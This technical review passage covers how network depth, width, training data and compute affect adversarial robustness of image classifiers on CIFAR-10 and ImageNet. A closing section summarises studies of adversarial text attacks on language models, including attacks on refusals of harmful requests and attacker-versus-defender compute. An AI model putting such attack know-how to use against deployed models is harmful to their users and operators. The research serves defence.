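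Robust accuracy correlated only weakly with total depth and total width, and it varied widely among networks that used the same amount of computation. Size may still help, because most of the 855 networks have lopsided shapes, and some are large only because they have many blocks or channels in a stage where these add little robustness. The fixed λ may also have hidden some of the benefit of width, since Wu and colleagues found that wide networks need a larger λ.

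To find good proportions, they compared networks with the same total depth and ranked them by robust accuracy. The best networks divided most of their blocks evenly between the first two stages and had fewer in the third. The worst had most of their blocks in the third stage. The same exercise for width favoured a narrow third stage and an especially wide second one. Averaging over the top-ranked networks gave these ratios for the blocks D and widening factors W of the three stages:

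$$D_1:D_2:D_3=2:2:1,\qquad W_1:W_2:W_3=2:2.5:1$$

The width ratio is close to the 10-10-4 setting that Hanxun Huang and colleagues found, so two separate searches support a narrow last stage.

The depth ranking is fair in terms of computation, because a block uses about the same number of FLOPs in every stage. The width ranking is slightly less fair, because FLOPs grow with the square of the widening factor, so an uneven network needs more computation than an even one whose widening factors have the same total. For example, widening factors of 8, 10 and 4 take about 12% more computation than 22/3 in every stage.

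### The share of depth

With the proportions between stages settled, one choice remains, which is how to divide the budget between depth and width. Huang and colleagues describe this choice by the depth share:

$$\text{depth share}=\frac{\text{total blocks}}{\text{total blocks}+\text{sum of widening factors}}$$

WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its depth share is 12/42, or 0.29. WRN-70-16 has a share of 0.41.

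They tried depth shares from 0.3 to 0.95 at several fixed FLOP budgets. At 5 billion FLOPs, a share of 0.3 gives about 11 blocks with widening factors of roughly 9, 12 and 5, while a share of 0.9 gives about 85 blocks with factors of roughly 3, 4 and 2. Robust accuracy rose steadily up to a share of about 0.7, a depth-to-width ratio of 7:3, and then fell quickly.

Accuracy under attack could plausibly fall at the deep end, because very narrow networks may be unable to use more depth. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in test loss, but does not measure accuracy under attack. The best depth depended on the width. In narrow networks, adding depth eventually became unreliable and could raise the test loss, while in wider networks the benefit of depth was much more stable.

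### A network for five billion FLOPs

The rule is specific enough to work out a network by hand. Let the third stage have d blocks and a widening factor of w. The stage ratios then give depths of 2d, 2d and d, which add up to 5d, and widening factors of 2w, 2.5w and w, which add up to 5.5w. Setting the depth share to 0.7 gives

$$\frac{5d}{5d+5.5w}=0.7\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\approx 2.57\,w$$

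The FLOP budget determines w. A standard block with widening factor k costs about 4.7k² million FLOPs in any stage. Adding up the blocks gives

$$4.7\times\big[2d(2w)^2+2d(2.5w)^2+d\,w^2\big]\approx 101\,d\,w^2\approx 260\,w^3\ \text{million}$$

For 5 billion FLOPs, w is about 2.68 and d is about 6.87. Rounding the results gives exactly the smallest network that Huang and colleagues list:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
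|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, calculated | 13.7 | 13.7 | 6.9 |
| Blocks, rounded | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Widening factor, calculated | 5.4 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| Widening factor, rounded | 5 | 7 | 3 |

The rounded network has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15, so its depth share is 35/50, or exactly 0.7. It has nearly three times as many blocks as WRN-28-10 for about the same FLOPs, but its widest layer has only 224 channels, compared with 640 in WRN-28-10. The second stage accounts for about 62% of the computation and the third for only 6%, whereas WRN-28-10 divides its computation about equally among its stages.

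FLOPs grow with w³, so doubling every depth and width takes eight times the computation. The 40-billion-FLOP network has almost exactly twice the depths and widths of the small one, with 27, 28 and 13 blocks and widening factors of 10, 14 and 6.

### Results of the new networks

Huang and colleagues changed the residual block as well as the shape of the network. They call the combination RobustResNet and define four sizes, A1 to A4. The table compares each with the standard network closest to it in FLOPs. All the networks had the same 100-epoch TRADES training, and the results are averages of three runs.

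| Network | Parameters | FLOPs per image | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
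| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 million | 19.9 billion | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

On CIFAR-10, RobustResNets are 2.8 to 3.5 points more robust than standard networks of similar cost, with a little over half the parameters. The smallest one is 1.6 points more robust than WRN-70-16, with about a fourteenth of the parameters. RobustResNet-A1 is also 1.5 points more robust than AdvRush, the best of three architectures that other researchers found by automated search.

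The gains from size are modest in both families. Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 adds 1.1 points with 7.5 times the FLOPs, and going from A1 to A4 adds 1.9 points with 7.7 times the FLOPs. More than half of those 1.9 points come from the first doubling of FLOPs.

### Separating the shape from the block

Much of the improvement comes from the redesigned block, a bottleneck block with a single 3 × 3 convolution between two 1 × 1 convolutions. It splits the channels into four parallel groups, then splits the 3 × 3 convolution further into eight parts linked in a hierarchy, so that later parts can build on the output of earlier ones.

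The last addition is a version of squeeze-and-excitation, which multiplies each channel by a factor that the network computes from the channel averages. The usual version lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.6 points, but it helped once Huang and colleagues added a shortcut around it.

They measured these changes one after another in networks with the shape of WRN-70-16. The last row, RobustResNet-A4, has the same new block and about the same FLOPs but follows the 7:3 rule:

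| Block and shape | Parameters | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard block, WRN-70-16 shape | 267 million | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck block | 265 million | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| With parallel groups | 265 million | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| With hierarchical convolutions | 262 million | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| With squeeze-and-excitation and a shortcut | 270 million | 60.48% | 57.78% |
| Same block, 7:3 shape | 147 million | 60.26% | 57.90% |

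With the new block in place, changing the shape barely changed robust accuracy, lowering it by 0.2 points under PGD and raising it by 0.1 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. It also cut the number of parameters by 46%. At this budget, RobustResNet-A4 is therefore more accurate than WRN-70-16 almost entirely because of the block, and it has fewer parameters because of the shape.

The scaling rule matters more with the standard block than with the new one. Huang and colleagues report that, even without the new block, the 5-billion-FLOP network was more robust than WRN-70-16 and about as robust as WRN-34-R, the best network from the 2021 search, which uses almost four times as many FLOPs. Under AutoAttack, they put the gain over standard networks at about 3 points for the block alone, 2.5 points for the shape alone, and at least 3.5 points for both. Independent gains would add up to about 5.5 points.

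The overlap may occur because hierarchical convolutions make each block deeper internally, so a network with this block may already have much of the depth that the 7:3 rule would otherwise provide. Repeating the search for the best depth share with the new block would test this. If the explanation is right, the peak should move below 0.7.

### A longer training recipe

The 100-epoch recipe made searching through hundreds of networks affordable, but it seems to exaggerate the advantage of the new design. Huang and colleagues also trained RobustResNets for 400 epochs, averaging the weights over training and using CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. They compared these networks with results that Rebuffi and colleagues had published for standard networks with a similar recipe. The figures show AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra images:

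| Network | 100 epochs | Longer recipe |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 51.66% | 57.50% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 54.42% | 59.39% |
| WRN-70-16 | 52.80% | 60.07% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 56.29% | 61.10% |

Under the longer recipe, the small RobustResNet's lead falls from 2.8 points to 1.9, and the large one's falls from 3.5 to 1.0. RobustResNet-A1 no longer beats WRN-70-16, though RobustResNet-A2 essentially equals it (60.00%) with 39 million parameters. Standard networks also benefit more from size, since the gap between the two standard networks grows from 1.1 to 2.6 points. Apparently, the short recipe did not train the largest standard network well.

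Adding 500,000 images narrowed the small network's lead further. RobustResNet-A1 reached 63.70%, compared with 62.80% for the best WRN-28-10 result that Huang and colleagues list.

Their tests of activation functions are another reason for caution. ReLU did at least as well as smoother alternatives in most cases under the short recipe, but the smooth function SiLU did better under the longer one. If the recipe can reverse this ranking, it could also change the best depth share. The fixed λ of 6 is a particular concern because it favours narrow networks. One could check this by retuning λ at a few depth shares.

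### What the 7:3 ratio depends on

The number 0.7 is meaningful only in the units used here. It comes from adding blocks to widening factors, and a widening factor of 1 means 16 channels in the first stage only because Zagoruyko and Komodakis chose that base. With a base of 8 channels, the same 5-billion-FLOP network would have widening factors of 10, 14 and 6 and a depth share of 35/65, or 0.54. Keeping the base at 16 but counting convolutions instead of blocks would give 70/85, or 0.82.

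The network is the same in each case, so this doesn't make the rule wrong for standard blocks. A change of units doesn't affect the claim that depth and width should grow in proportion, each with the cube root of the FLOPs. But the rule doesn't define a unit of depth or width for other kinds of block, so anyone who applies the ratio to them has to choose the units. The rule also fixes the proportions of exactly three stages, while residual networks for ImageNet usually have four.

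### A range of ratios for ImageNet

*Robust Principles* replaces the fixed ratio with a range that applies to any number of stages. For each stage except the last, Peng and colleagues divide the number of channels in a 3 × 3 convolution by the number of blocks, then take the average:

$$\text{width–depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}$$

Here W is a number of channels, not a widening factor, and n is the number of stages. In the first three stages of ResNet-50, W is 64, 128 and 256, and there are 3, 4 and 6 blocks. The ratios of W to blocks are 21.3, 32 and 42.7, which average 32.

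Peng and colleagues randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, keeping the size near ResNet-50's 26 million parameters. They trained the networks on ImageNet with a fast one-step method and tested them against ten-step PGD attacks. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the width-to-depth ratio rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to zero. They then selected the most accurate 10% of networks at each of three attack radii and found that the three groups shared ratios from 7.5 to 13.5.

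The range was tested by giving ResNet-50 the same 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks as the best arrangement in *RobArch*, with widths of 36, 72, 140 and 270, for a width-to-depth ratio of 8.99. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 4/255 rose from 30.59% to 33.87%, and clean accuracy rose from 56.05% to 57.85%. The standard deviations were below 0.2 points, so chance doesn't explain the gain. Changing the first layers, adding squeeze-and-excitation and replacing ReLU with SiLU then brought robust accuracy to 39.65%. Depth and width therefore account for 3.3 points of the 9.1-point gain in robust accuracy.

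The comparison with ResNet-50's ratio of 32 is less certain. If the blocks kept ResNet-50's internal proportions, the listed widths would give about 8 million parameters, not the 25.8 million that Peng and colleagues report. The blocks must be wider in some other way, so the two ratios may not measure quite the same thing.

### Comparing the two rules

For networks with standard blocks, both rules can be put in the same units. "Ra" marks the networks that Peng and colleagues redesigned:

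| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | Width–depth ratio | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 160, 320, 640 | 60.0 | 0.29 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 256, 512, 1,024 | 34.9 | 0.41 |
| 7:3 rule, 5 billion FLOPs | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224, 192 | 10.9 | 0.70 |
| 7:3 rule, 40 billion FLOPs | 27, 28, 13 | 160, 448, 384 | 11.0 | 0.69 |
| Ra WRN-28-10 | 14, 16, 3 | 128, 256, 512 | 12.6 | 0.58 |
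| Ra WRN-70-16 | 30, 31, 10 | 216, 432, 864 | 10.6 | 0.64 |

The two rules agree surprisingly well. With the stage ratios of Huang and colleagues, a depth share of 0.7 always gives a width–depth ratio of about 10.9, near the middle of the range found on ImageNet. That range corresponds to depth shares between 0.65 and 0.77. The two groups used different images, training methods and numbers of stages, so their agreement is decent evidence that standard wide residual networks are too shallow for their width.

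Some of the agreement may be luck. The RobustResNets have twice as many channels in their 3 × 3 convolutions as the standard-block networks in the table, so their width–depth ratios are around 22, well outside the range, yet they are very robust. Quite different networks also fall within the range. Ra WRN-28-10 has a wide last stage with few blocks, while the 7:3 rule reduces both the width and the number of blocks in that stage.

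Peng and colleagues matched parameters but not FLOPs, so their CIFAR-10 gains took more compute than the comparison suggests. Judging by its layer sizes, Ra WRN-28-10 needs nearly 10 billion FLOPs per image, compared with 5.2 billion for WRN-28-10. With ordinary PGD training, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 3.5 points higher (51.96% against 48.45%). With TRADES, it was only 0.3 points higher (52.10% against 51.79%), even though Ra WRN-28-10 also has the new activation function and squeeze-and-excitation.

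The advantage of RobustResNets is also larger with ordinary PGD training. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, RobustResNet-A1 led WRN-28-10 by 5.1 points with PGD training, 2.6 with TRADES and 1.5 with MART. A better loss function may provide some of the same benefit as a better architecture.

On ImageNet, all the changes together had a larger effect. With multi-step PGD training, they raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255 from 34.96% to 44.14%. For WRN-101-2, accuracy rose from 42.00% to 48.94% while the parameter count fell from 127 million to 104 million. Peng and colleagues don't separate the effects of depth and width in these longer runs. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of their largest network shrank to 0.4 points when they trained it on 50 million generated images.

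*NERO-Net* (2026), which uses evolutionary search to design robust convolutional networks, argues that because studies like these rely on adversarial training, it is hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes. The different gains under PGD training and TRADES support this concern. But accuracy after adversarial training is what matters when choosing the size of an adversarially trained network. Testing each shape with several training methods would be a more useful response to the concern.

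### Choosing or growing the shape during training

Some later methods avoid a fixed rule. *ProARD* (2025) trains one large network that contains many smaller ones with different depths, widths and expansions (the factor by which a block widens its channels inside). With five stages, two to four layers per stage, and three choices each of width and expansion for every layer, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible networks. Training first varies the width, then also the depth, and finally the expansion. This lets users choose a network to fit a budget after training, but it doesn't identify which proportions are best.

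*GRAPE*, from June 2026, instead adds channels while the network trains. Ye and colleagues start with a ResNet-18 in which each of the eight blocks has a quarter of its usual channels between its two convolutions. At regular intervals they choose one block and multiply its number of inner channels by about 1.15, so a block reaches its full width after being chosen ten times. The new channels initially have outgoing weights of zero, so adding them doesn't change the network's outputs.

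To choose the block, they estimate how many independent directions its outputs use on attacked images. They compute the singular values of the outputs over a batch, divide them by their sum to get shares pᵢ, and calculate the effective rank:

$$r=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

If the outputs vary equally in 40 directions and not at all in any others, r is 40. The method then divides r by the number of inner channels and widens the block with the highest result. A block with an r of 30 and 50 inner channels scores 0.6, so the method would widen it before a block with an r of 40 and 100 inner channels, which scores 0.4.

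The comparisons on CIFAR-10 use 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255. "Stabilized" means training adds a smoothing penalty based partly on small changes to the weights.

| Method | FLOPs, relative | Parameters, relative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth only | 0.996 | 0.748 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilized, fixed ResNet-18 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
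| Stabilized, growth in a fixed order | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Stabilized, guided growth (GRAPE) | 1.009 | 0.786 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

Ye and colleagues emphasize the improvement from 51.70% to 56.94%, but the smoothing penalty alone provides 4.4 of those 5.2 points. Guided growth adds 0.9 points to the stabilized network, or 1.6 points without stabilization. Growing the blocks in a fixed order ends with the same ResNet-18 architecture as ordinary training, yet scores 0.5 points higher than the stabilized fixed network. This suggests that the order in which a network gains capacity may matter as well as its final shape, but the difference is small and Ye and colleagues give only one figure per method.

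The saving in parameters is clearer. GRAPE uses 21% fewer parameters than ResNet-18 at nearly the same FLOPs, which is possible only if capacity has moved from the late blocks to the early ones. This fits the finding that robust networks do well with a small last stage. But with small batches, the score could favour early blocks even if the late blocks needed more capacity. It divides the effective rank, which can't exceed the number of images in the batch, by the number of inner channels, which is highest in the late blocks.

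Ye and colleagues tested only ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and they note that the method still needs testing with AutoAttack and larger networks. They also matched only the FLOPs of the finished networks, so the results don't show which method reaches a given robust accuracy with the least training computation.

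## Scaling network size together with data and compute

Scaling rules for depth and width allocate the FLOPs of a single forward pass. The compute needed for a whole training run also depends on how many images the network sees, and so does the benefit of a larger network. When a network trains only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, robust overfitting limits how long training remains useful. Generated images largely remove this limit, so researchers can study how to divide training compute between parameters and images.

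### More images for the same network

In late 2020, the top CIFAR-10 entry in RobustBench (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*), a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, was a WRN-70-16 trained with extra data, which reached 65.87% robust accuracy. The same architecture reached 57.14% without the extra data. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) improved on the 57.14% result by 13.6 points, reaching 70.69% without a larger network or outside images.

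The extra images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images step by step. The model was trained on CIFAR-10's own training images. Image quality made a large difference, as measured by FID (Fréchet inception distance), which is lower when generated images are statistically more like real ones. WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 57.8% with a million images with an FID of 35.5, and 63.4% with a million images with an FID of 1.8.

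Generating more images doesn't lengthen training here, because each epoch always contains 50,000 images, most of them generated. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy for WRN-28-10 after 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Final epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
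| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting disappears by 500,000 generated images, and accuracy levels off soon afterwards. Zekai Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the network's limited capacity. But training time must also be part of the explanation, because at 35,000 generated images per epoch, 400 epochs cover only about 14 million of the 50 million. With 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the same network's accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. Without generated images, doubling the epochs from 400 to 800 lowered its best accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

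A larger network still helped in every comparison:

| Images and norm | Generated images | WRN-28-10 | WRN-70-16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 1 million | 63.35% | 65.54% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 50 million | 67.17% | 70.69% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 1 million | 35.65% | 38.69% | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 50 million | 38.83% | 42.67% | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 1 million | 79.98% | 81.16% | 1.2 |
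| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 50 million | 83.63% | 84.86% | 1.2 |

In the ℓ∞ norm, the gain from size grows with more images and longer training, but in the ℓ2 norm it doesn't. With 50 million images, the larger network also trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 1,600. This probably explains little of its advantage, because the same change added only 0.1 points to WRN-28-10 in the 20-million-image test. The gains from size may be larger than measured, because both networks used a regularization weight λ of 5, and Wu and colleagues found that wider networks need a larger λ.

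The larger network is not always the better use of compute, though. WRN-70-16 reached 67.92% after 800 epochs with 5 million generated images. WRN-28-10 reached 67.31% after 2,400 epochs, using about 40% as much computation.

### A formula for loss under attack

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, expresses this tradeoff as a formula. They trained eight wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. The images came from seven generators of different quality, and each network saw each image about once. Training every network on every dataset accounts for 232 of their 238 training runs.

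With P for the number of parameters and N for the number of images (the paper writes N and D), their main formula for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}+\frac{B}{N^{0.23}}+E$$

where B and E depend on image quality:

$$B=9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E=0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and doubling the number of parameters reduces it by 15%. The second is the loss due to the limited number of images, and doubling that number also reduces it by 15%. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images of the same quality. Worse images raise E, which scaling can't reduce, and lower B, so adding more of them helps less. For the best generator, with an FID of 1.65, B is 7.53 and E is 0.561.

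The loss is the TRADES loss with λ = 5, measured under 40 steps of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss. To convert it to accuracy under that attack, Bartoldson and colleagues fit a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L$$

Lowering the loss by 0.01 therefore adds about 0.75 points.

They fitted the constants to results from four generators, and the formula then accurately predicted the results for two others. It predicted poorly for the worst generator, which had an FID of 35.5. Including that generator required a more complicated formula, in which poor images cause overfitting sooner.

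### Dividing a training budget

One TRADES update with a ten-step attack costs as much as about 27 forward passes. Finding the attacked image takes 21 of them, and computing the loss and its gradient takes the other 6. Each forward pass takes about 290 FLOPs per parameter, because a convolution applies each weight at many positions. (This counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so the figures are twice those given earlier for wide residual networks.) A whole run therefore takes about

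$$\text{training FLOPs}\approx 7{,}822\times P\times N$$

The usual estimate for training a language model has a factor of 6, where N is the number of tokens (pieces of text).

The 70.69% run of Zekai Wang and colleagues makes a good example. It had 267 million parameters and saw 2,000 × 50,000 = 100 million images, counting repeats, so it took about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. For this budget, P × N must equal 2.67 × 10¹⁶. At the best split, moving a little of the budget from images to parameters lowers the first term by exactly as much as it raises the second. This happens when

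$$0.24\times\frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}}=0.23\times\frac{7.53}{N^{0.23}}$$

Replacing N with 2.67 × 10¹⁶/P and solving gives about 93 million parameters and 287 million images:

| | Parameters | Images seen | Loss from size | Loss from data | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier run | 267 million | 100 million | 0.0635 | 0.1088 | 0.5610 | 0.7333 |
| Best split | 93 million | 287 million | 0.0818 | 0.0854 | 0.5610 | 0.7282 |

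The two exponents are almost equal, so the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at almost the same rate. With a hundred times as much compute, both should be roughly ten times larger.

The best network size grows faster with compute when the images are poor. In a separate analysis, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a power law to the size of the network in the best run at each compute budget. The best number of parameters grew as FLOPs^0.56 with good images and as FLOPs^0.73 with the worst ones. If more images add little, it is better to spend extra compute on a larger network.

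### The earlier network was too large for its budget

All their methods indicated that the earlier run had used too many parameters and too few images. To test this, they trained WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same compute as the earlier run. It reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.9 points above the earlier network, with less than a third of the parameters. They also matched the earlier result with 20% fewer training FLOPs, while the formula predicts a saving of about 23%.

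These comparisons don't isolate the effect of network size, because the new runs also used better and more varied images. According to the formula, the better split accounts for only 0.4 points, so the images may explain some of the rest.

A WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with about seven times as much compute as the earlier run, reached 73.71%, a gain of 3.0 points. The formula predicts a gain of 2.9 points, so it remained accurate somewhat beyond the largest runs used to fit it.

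A network is "too large" only relative to the training budget. If the number of images is fixed and compute is not, a larger network always has a lower loss under the formula, since raising P lowers the first term and leaves the others unchanged. Someone who expects to classify many images may prefer a network smaller than the best split suggests. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a network half that size requires only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss.

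### A predicted ceiling near 90%

With unlimited parameters and unlimited images of perfect quality, the formula gives a loss of 0.48, or about 90% accuracy. With images from the best generator, the maximum accuracy is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 images. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 about 3,000 years.

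To estimate human performance, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that WRN-94-16 had misclassified. On average, they got about 64% right. If they had also got the other 7,371 attacked images right, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

Human accuracy of about 90.5% is close to the predicted ceiling for networks, but the attack does not explain all of the human errors. The same people were about 25 points more accurate on the original versions of the 2,629 images, but still got about 11% wrong. Those errors make up roughly 3 of the 9.5 points by which people fell short of 100%.

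The researchers, helped by GPT-4's classifications, judged 727 of the attacked images to be invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. Some showed nothing recognizable, while others clearly showed an object of the wrong class. Removing them raises WRN-94-16's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain why 100% is out of reach, but the network still trails people by about 17 points without them, so its lower accuracy must have another cause.

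### Reasons to doubt the extrapolation

The ceiling is partly built into the formula, because E is a constant that neither parameters nor images can reduce. The power law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the best run at each budget has no such constant. At 10²⁵ FLOPs, with images of nearly the same quality as the best generator's, it predicts a loss of 0.50, which is below the main formula's minimum of 0.56. Their more complicated formula also has a minimum loss, but its ceiling for perfect images is about 87%. All three formulas fit the existing runs reasonably well, and the largest of those runs used less than a hundred-millionth of 10³⁰ FLOPs.

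The fit also leaves out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because they did worse than the formula predicts. WRN-82-8 falls in this excluded range. The exclusion seems harmless in its case, since it did well in practice and including the missing runs lowers the best size in the worked example only from 93 million to about 88 million parameters. But the exclusion is a good reason not to use the formula to justify much smaller networks.

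The factor of 7,822 applies only to wide residual networks with standard proportions. The RobustResNets of Shihua Huang and colleagues need nearly twice as many FLOPs per parameter, so their best split would differ. Better training methods could also change the constants. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training classifiers to match a diffusion model's internal representations as well as training them on its images.

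### A much flatter curve

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained 320 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, in four sizes from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16. They also varied the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and trained with and without a million generated images. Taking the best network at each level of compute, they found that accuracy under AutoAttack grew as

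$$\text{accuracy}\propto \text{FLOPs}^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts a gain of about 3 points from using ten times the compute of the earlier best run, if the numbers of parameters and images grow together.

The difference probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues used at most a million generated images, so their extra compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks or more passes over the same images. Once they added generated images, network size mattered more and the choice of loss mattered less. Their exponent therefore mostly describes what happens when compute grows but the amount of data doesn't.

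They also had trouble reproducing earlier work. Using the published settings for a WRN-70-16, they reached 59.92% instead of the reported 63.58%, even after checking their code carefully. The shortfall of 3.7 points is larger than the gain their power law predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, so small details of training can apparently matter as much as a very large difference in scale. They trained each network only once, so some of the shortfall could be chance, but five runs of one network by Zekai Wang and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 0.12 points.

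### A billion parameters on ImageNet

Robust accuracy has risen much faster on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record 38.61% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached 71.0%, 11.4 points above the previous best.

The network, ViT-g/14, is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and uses attention to combine information from all of them. It has about a billion parameters, compared with at most 200 million in earlier work on robust ImageNet classifiers. The training images came mainly from DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. These images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using a text encoder already trained to relate captions to images.

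Ordinary adversarial training at this scale would cost too much, so Zeyu Wang and colleagues divided it into two stages:

1. A long first stage uses small images and weak attacks. By default, the images are 112 × 112 pixels and the attack takes one step.
2. A short second stage uses full-sized images of 224 × 224 pixels and three attack steps.

In a test with a smaller transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD only from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the second stage, robust accuracy fell to 39.3%.

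The 11.4-point gain combines the effects of a larger network, far more data and a different training method, so the effect of size can't be isolated. A better comparison is with ViT-H/14, which has roughly 0.6 billion parameters and was trained with the same data and schedule. Zeyu Wang and colleagues report robust accuracy of 69.8% for ViT-H/14 and 71.0% for ViT-g/14, with clean accuracy of 83.9% for both. The larger network was also slightly better against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. The 1.2-point gain is believable but not very precise, because they ran AutoAttack on only 5,000 images.

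*Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, presented in 2025, reports a slightly higher ImageNet result of 71.54%. It describes both generated data and larger models as crucial, but also reports that swings in the loss during training led to overfitting. More data may therefore bring new training problems.

The 71% on ImageNet and 73.71% on CIFAR-10 are not directly comparable, because ImageNet's usual radius is half of CIFAR-10's. But the ImageNet results are evidence against reading Debenedetti and colleagues' title as a general claim. Scaling compute, data and network size together has brought large gains on ImageNet, although scaling compute alone brought little on CIFAR-10.

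### Language models with and without adversarial training

An attacker can change a language model's input by adding text instead of shifting pixels. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested how size affects robustness to such changes in two families of models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). Most of the tests were classification tasks, such as recognizing spam. The study measured the attack success rate, the share of texts classified correctly before the attack that the model gets wrong after it.

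Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that involved comparing word lengths.

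Among Qwen2.5 models that generate text, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example. This is plausible, but the models' developers carried out that training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of size.

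In their own adversarial training, they repeatedly attacked the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean texts. This quickly made models of every size more robust. To reach a given attack success rate, larger models needed fewer examples but more FLOPs, because each example took more computation to process. A larger model is therefore better when attacked examples are scarce, and a smaller one is better when compute is scarce. This differs from the CIFAR-10 results partly because the language models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text before adversarial training began.

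Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed. After training on attacks that added text at the end, they kept most of their robustness when the added text came slightly earlier, while smaller models kept less. No model stayed reliably robust when the added text came at the beginning.

For a model of any given size, attackers had the advantage. If the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling the attack compute. But attacks on larger models needed more compute relative to defense. If that trend continued, defense could eventually require less compute than attack, though Howe and colleagues didn't observe this at any size they tested. They also note that more efficient adversarial training could shift the balance toward the defender.

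Defenders can also use extra compute when the model answers rather than during training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tested smaller models that handle both images and text, finds that this can greatly improve robustness if training has prepared the model to follow security instructions under attack. Extra compute that improved performance on clean inputs did not necessarily improve it on attacked ones.
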